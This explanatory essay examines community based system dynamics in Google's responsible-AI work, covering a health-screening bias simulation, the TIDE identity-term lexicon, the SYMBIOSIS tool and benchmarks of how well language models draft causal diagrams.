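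Martin and colleagues acknowledge that critics faulted Forrester's model for reflecting his and his collaborators' views and neglecting those of people who lived in cities or had other politics. They reply that this criticism led the field to develop participatory methods, and that diagrams let others challenge a modeller's assumptions. The reply is reasonable but incomplete. Forrester used diagrams too, so putting assumptions on paper is not enough, and people who disagree with them must also have the power to change the model.

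Simulation may also repeat the formalism trap by reducing fairness to a formula. The lending example comes close to this by representing fairness as the distance between two credit score curves. Martin and colleagues answer that causal loop diagrams are informal and incomplete, and that communities should negotiate what fairness means. Schwöbel and Remmers (2022) make a more positive case for modelling in *The Long Arc of Fairness*. They argue that setting out ethical goals, measures and later effects together in a model exposes hidden value judgements. A model can do this, but only if people remain free to reject the measure, even if it is the only one with good data.

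In *Misabstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2025), De Troya, Kernahan and colleagues define a misabstraction as a representation that omits critical context and so causes problems when people use it. They examined the tender documents for a system that the Dutch public employment service wanted to buy to match jobseekers with vacancies. The documents covered security and privacy in detail, but they set no minimum standard for match quality, required no tests for bias and did not mention non-discrimination law. They also included no complaints procedure for jobseekers, though the service may have had one elsewhere. Nobody had built the system yet, so the study identifies risks rather than actual harm.

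De Troya and colleagues stress that whoever has the power to draw a boundary can impose their own priorities, sometimes without realising it. They also argue that people keep renegotiating what counts as context, so no fixed representation can capture it. Martin and colleagues partly allow for this by asking teams to revise their models with new participants, but a product team eventually has to write down its requirements. How much to leave out at that point is still unsettled, and De Troya and colleagues call for more research on it. Their Dutch case suggests that teams can find some omissions without simulation. A careful reader who knows the common failures of hiring software could have spotted the missing bias tests. Modelling is more useful for effects that build up slowly, such as a group gradually giving up on applying for loans.

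## What has Google done with the framework, and what did it find?

The most interesting finding came from a simulation of health screening, in which a diagnostic algorithm looked better for Black patients than it was because fewer of its mistakes were discovered. Google researchers have since worked mainly on tools that give developers societal context, and there is little evidence yet on whether these lead to fairer products.

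### SCOUTS and the problem understanding chasm

Developers tend to know a problem through data, while the people who live with it know it through experience. In the 2023 post, Martin calls this divide the "problem understanding chasm" and blames it for the health-care algorithm that used spending as a measure of need. At the time, he headed Societal Context Understanding Tools and Solutions (SCOUTS), a Google Research team whose job was to bridge the divide with "scalable, trustworthy societal context knowledge".

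SCOUTS chose community based system dynamics to gather this knowledge and the 2020 model of agents, precepts and artifacts to organise it. For example, a developer might record a patient's distrust of hospitals as a precept and the resulting gap in medical records as an artifact. Martin hypothesises that precepts matter most. He says it is still an open question how to collect people's causal theories fairly and turn them into something developers can use.

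It is unclear whether SCOUTS still exists. It had belonged to one of the Responsible AI teams in Google's research division. Google moved those teams to Google DeepMind in April 2024, according to the company's *Building for our AI future*. In March 2025, *SYMBIOSIS* (Sethi, Martin and Klu, 2025), a paper about software for exploring system diagrams, still listed Martin's affiliation as Google Research. By August, the slides for Martin's talk *How AI Can Help System Dynamics (SD)* listed the Global Institute for the Learning Society instead. An undated Google Research page, still online in January 2026, describes SCOUTS's mission in the present tense.

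### A model of health screening

In January 2019, seventy people attended a system dynamics workshop at a conference of Data for Black Lives, a movement that wants data science to benefit Black people. A few of them later joined monthly video calls, held from September 2019 to January 2020, to model racial bias in medical algorithms. Kuhlberg, Headen and colleagues (2020) describe the resulting model in *Advancing Community Engaged Approaches to Identifying Structural Drivers of Racial Bias*. Two to six people joined each call besides the three organisers. Eight took part in total, and only one of them attended every call.

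The organisers had planned to study how accurately an algorithm detects illness, which was how the news framed the issue. During the first call, participants changed the question to what share of people with a condition get effective treatment. Early versions of the model covered little beyond data collection and training, which prompted the question "Where are the people?" So participation changed what the model was about, as Martin and colleagues had hoped. Participants had less control over the mathematics. Martin describes the method as letting communities model their problems "directly without intermediaries", but here the organisers worked out the equations and starting values in separate calls.

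The simulation follows people who develop a condition such as cancer. If they go for screening and the algorithm detects the condition, they may start treatment, depending on their insurance, the availability of care and their trust in medicine. If the algorithm misses it, they get sicker. Those with enough trust seek help again when their symptoms worsen, but late treatment succeeds less often.

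Trust depends partly on memories. Successful treatments add to a stock of good memories, deaths add to a stock of bad ones, and both fade with time. Participants knew from their own lives that bad experiences stay with people longer, so the organisers set memories of deaths to last ten years and good memories to last five. The model uses separate figures for Black and White Americans, and Black Americans start with less trust and more memories of death. This reflects events such as the Tuskegee study, in which government researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated. Black Americans in the model also have less insurance and less access to treatment.

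Kuhlberg and colleagues ran the model for 20 years and introduced each policy at the start of year five. A 15% increase in the screening rate raised the share of Black Americans treated by only about 2%, and their trust by half a percentage point. More screening led to more correct diagnoses but also more missed ones, and the resulting deaths held trust down. The modellers next tested a campaign to publicise good experiences, which they represented by making good memories last eight years. Over the 20 years, the campaign raised treatment only slightly more than screening had, but it raised trust much more. When they ran the model for another 20 years, 5% more Black Americans received treatment.

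The publicity campaign changes how long people remember good treatment, but it does not improve the algorithm or the treatment. If Black patients distrust medicine partly because it serves them badly, a campaign could persuade them to trust an algorithm that still misses more of their illnesses. Kuhlberg and colleagues also held insurance and the availability of treatment fixed and tested no policy to improve either, so the model cannot show whether it is better to work on trust or on access.

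Martin's post describes what appears to be the same model, but presents it as a theory of the "data gap", the shortage of medical data from marginalised groups, with trust as the key to closing it. More data may help a developer, but the participants had deliberately moved away from the data gap because they wanted to know who gets treated.

### Why missed diagnoses stay hidden

An algorithm's developers learn that it missed a case only if the patient comes back and gets the right diagnosis. In the model, Black patients come back less often because they have less trust, so more of the algorithm's mistakes on them stay hidden. Some illustrative numbers, not taken from the paper, show how large the effect can be.

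| | White patients | Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| Ill people screened | 100 | 100 |
| Cases the algorithm detects | 80 | 70 |
| Cases it misses | 20 | 30 |
| Missed cases that come to light | 16 | 6 |
| True detection rate | 80% | 70% |
| Apparent detection rate | 80 / 96 = 83% | 70 / 76 = 92% |

The algorithm is worse for Black patients but appears better. Suppose the developers collect more training data until the apparent rate reaches 90%. If they judge each group separately, they immediately stop collecting data on Black patients and continue with White patients. If they use the average of the two rates, 88%, they continue with both groups.

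Kuhlberg and colleagues found the same pattern when they tested these two rules. Both increased treatment, but the rule that used the average did more good. This is uncomfortable because checking performance separately for each group is a standard way to look for unfairness. The result doesn't justify relying on averages, which can hide a group's bad results. It would be better to look for the hidden mistakes, for example by following up a random sample of people whose screening found nothing. Lenders have a similar problem with the applicants they reject.

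The mechanism is convincing because it requires only simple arithmetic and a difference in follow-up. The sizes of the effects are much less certain. The model represents no particular disease, so the modellers had no historical trend to fit and started it in equilibrium. They based its values on real data where they could find any, and they say its behaviour depends on how one models trust. They also doubt that developers monitor their algorithms after release as closely as the model assumes. The algorithm was hypothetical, and Kuhlberg and colleagues report no change to any deployed product.

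### Perspective and a lexicon of identity terms

In his post, Martin names one product, Perspective, which scores how toxic an online comment is. It belongs to Jigsaw, a Google unit that works on threats to open societies. Martin writes that Jigsaw used "structured societal context knowledge" to reduce bias in Perspective, both in preparing data and in evaluating the model, but he gives no figures.

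A toxicity classifier learns from comments that people have labelled. If the word "gay" appears mostly in abusive comments, the classifier may learn to treat any comment containing it as toxic. Developers can add harmless comments that contain the word, but first they have to identify which comments mention which groups.

In *TIDE*, Klu and Sethi (2023) built a lexicon of 15,123 identity terms for this purpose. It covers race, nationality and ethnicity, religion, and sexual orientation and gender. It also records whether a term is neutral or pejorative and whether it has other meanings, as "black" does. An older list, which Klu and Sethi associate with Perspective, had 50 terms and none of this information.

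Klu and Sethi then highlighted the terms for people who were labelling comments. When annotators had to mark which groups a comment mentioned, they took 44.8% less time, and a standard measure of their agreement rose from about 0.40 to 0.76. When they judged toxicity, agreement rose by 14% if they could see each term's group and connotation. This doesn't show that their labels were more accurate, since people who see the same hint may simply follow it. Klu and Sethi got more useful results from training a classifier on data that included copies of comments with one identity term swapped for another. On artificial test sentences, it was the most accurate of the classifiers they compared and performed most evenly across groups.

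This may or may not be the work that Jigsaw used. Klu and Sethi were at Google Research and copied Perspective's labelling task, which suggests a connection. However, they ran their experiments on public datasets with their own models, and Martin dates the Jigsaw announcement to 2022, a year before *TIDE*. Jigsaw might have used an earlier version of the lexicon.

In either case, a lexicon like this improves the data inside the old boundary. Knowing that a word is a slur is a kind of societal context, and it makes a classifier better. But the lexicon contains no causal theories or feedback loops, and it does not require anyone to ask whether a toxicity score is a good response to online abuse. Klu and Sethi say that crowdsourcing does not ensure a range of perspectives, and they suggest that future projects give the groups concerned a say in how others use their data. Martin also implies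 that this work did not address the main problem when he writes in his post that SCOUTS would concentrate on problem understanding from then on.

Jigsaw will shut down Perspective after 31 December 2026 because AI has advanced and demand for a standalone tool has fallen, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

### SYMBIOSIS

In the 2025 talk, Martin quotes a product manager who loved a system dynamics workshop but then found the method "way too hard" to fit into everyday work. The manager said that the software was expensive and difficult, and that the team would need too much time to learn it. This was in May 2019, a year before the proposal to put the method into product sprints. Martin writes in his post that community groups can begin drawing causal loop diagrams within two hours, so learning the basic notation may be less of an obstacle than building and maintaining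 a model.

SYMBIOSIS is meant to lower this barrier. It combines a searchable collection of published system dynamics models with a "co-pilot", a language model that explains a diagram in plain language or drafts one from a description. To make the published diagrams searchable, Sethi and colleagues instructed Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to read images of causal loop diagrams and list their variables, arrows, signs and loops.

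The paper's one performance figure concerns a different part of the system, a classifier that sorts research papers by the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals. Its precision was 0.86, meaning that 86% of the labels it assigned were correct, and its recall was 0.67, meaning that it found 67% of the labels it should have assigned. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × 0.86 × 0.67 / (0.86 + 0.67) ≈ 0.75

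This measures how well users can browse the collection by topic, not whether the co-pilot translates diagrams correctly. Sethi and colleagues ran only "cursory tests" of the translation. They report no user study, so it is not known whether product managers would find this easier than the software they rejected in 2019.

Sethi and colleagues hope the collection will give developers access to community knowledge, but a published model may contain only the views of the experts who built it. Kuhlberg and colleagues had noted that earlier system dynamics work on racism was mostly led by experts. A developer who consults such models instead of the people affected could end up with a more sophisticated understanding that still leaves out what those people know.

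### How well do language models build system dynamics models?

Schoenberg, Girard and colleagues (2025) tested what Sethi and colleagues did not. In *How Well Can AI Build SD Models?*, they gave 11 language models sentences about made-up things, along the lines of "the more florbs there are, the fewer wibbets there are", and asked each model to turn them into causes, effects and plus or minus signs. Because the words were nonsense, the models could not rely on what they had learned about the world. On average the models passed about 53% of the tests, although two passed all 24. GPT-4o found every causal link but failed 14 tests by getting signs wrong. It made mistakes when fewer of one thing meant fewer of another, which still calls for a plus sign.

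The models also had to follow instructions, such as including at least eight feedback loops in an explanation of road rage. They passed 66.7% of these tests on average, and most often failed by including too few loops. The best model overall, GPT-4.5 Preview, passed 92.9% of all the tests.

*BEAMS* (Metcalf and Schoenberg, 2026) compares seven newer models from Google and Anthropic on a larger set of tests. An open collaboration based at the University at Buffalo maintains the tests.

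| Task | Number of tests | Lowest and highest overall score | Weakest area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing causal diagrams | 53 | 71.7% to 88.7% | Causal reasoning: 0 or 1 of 3 tests |
| Building simulation models | 46 | 52.2% to 63.0% | Fixing errors: 0 to 3 of 7 tests |
| Discussing an existing model | 17 | 64.7% to 94.1% | Explaining its behaviour: 3 to 5 of 6 tests |

In the causal reasoning tests, a language model reads a short text about a real situation and must produce the variables and links that experts consider essential. Leitch (2026) used the same 53 diagram tests in *Benchmarking System Dynamics AI Assistants* and found a similar weakness. Models that run on a company's servers passed 75% to 89% of the tests overall, but none passed more than two of the three causal reasoning tests. Three tests are thin evidence, and more recent models may do better, although Metcalf and Schoenberg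 found that newer and more expensive models did not always score higher.

Leitch also tested models that run on the user's own computer. These could suit a community that does not want to send a detailed account of its vulnerabilities to a technology company. The best of them passed 77%, but it took up about 250 GB of storage and ran on a machine with 512 GB of memory, which few community groups own.

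### Whose causal theory is it?

A language model can make modelling quicker. *Generative AI-assisted Participatory Modeling in Socio-Environmental Planning under Deep Uncertainty* (2026) describes a procedure that turns an informal account of a problem into a structured model in a few rounds, and then turns that model into a working program. The paper argues that this should encourage more people to take part, but acknowledges that the program may contain errors.

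If the language model adds ideas of its own, the result may no longer record people's own theories. The nonsense-word tests measure faithful translation reasonably well, since the right answer contains only what was in the sentences. But they are far easier than a real conversation, in which people hesitate, contradict each other and leave causes unstated.

The causal reasoning tests instead reward agreement with experts. That is useful to a modeller who wants to know what is missing from a diagram. It could do harm in a community session, where a language model might fill gaps in a family's account of missed court hearings with experts' usual explanation. The finished diagram would look like the family's theory, and the developer could not tell which parts came from the family.

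Schoenberg and colleagues note that children, older adults, indigenous societies and people with little internet access may be missing from the text that language models are trained on. Citing the 2020 paper, they warn that a model is biased if it excludes the causal views of people with direct experience. These are often the people community based system dynamics is meant to reach, and a language model is least likely to reproduce their views accurately.

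A machine-written first draft could also end the discussion too early. A language model might well have answered the organisers' original question about health algorithms with a neat diagram of accuracy and training data. That question changed to one about treatment only through conversation. In the 2025 talk, Martin argued that AI should assist people and that building models in groups is "the backbone of the practice".

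It would be safer for people to talk first. The language model would then draft a diagram only from what they said and explain it in plain language so that they could correct it. SYMBIOSIS has the features needed for this. The procedure could be tested by asking participants, including those who disagreed with the majority, whether the diagram shows what they meant. Metcalf and Schoenberg are considering tests of whether a tool can express alternative perspectives, but had not built any by May 2026.
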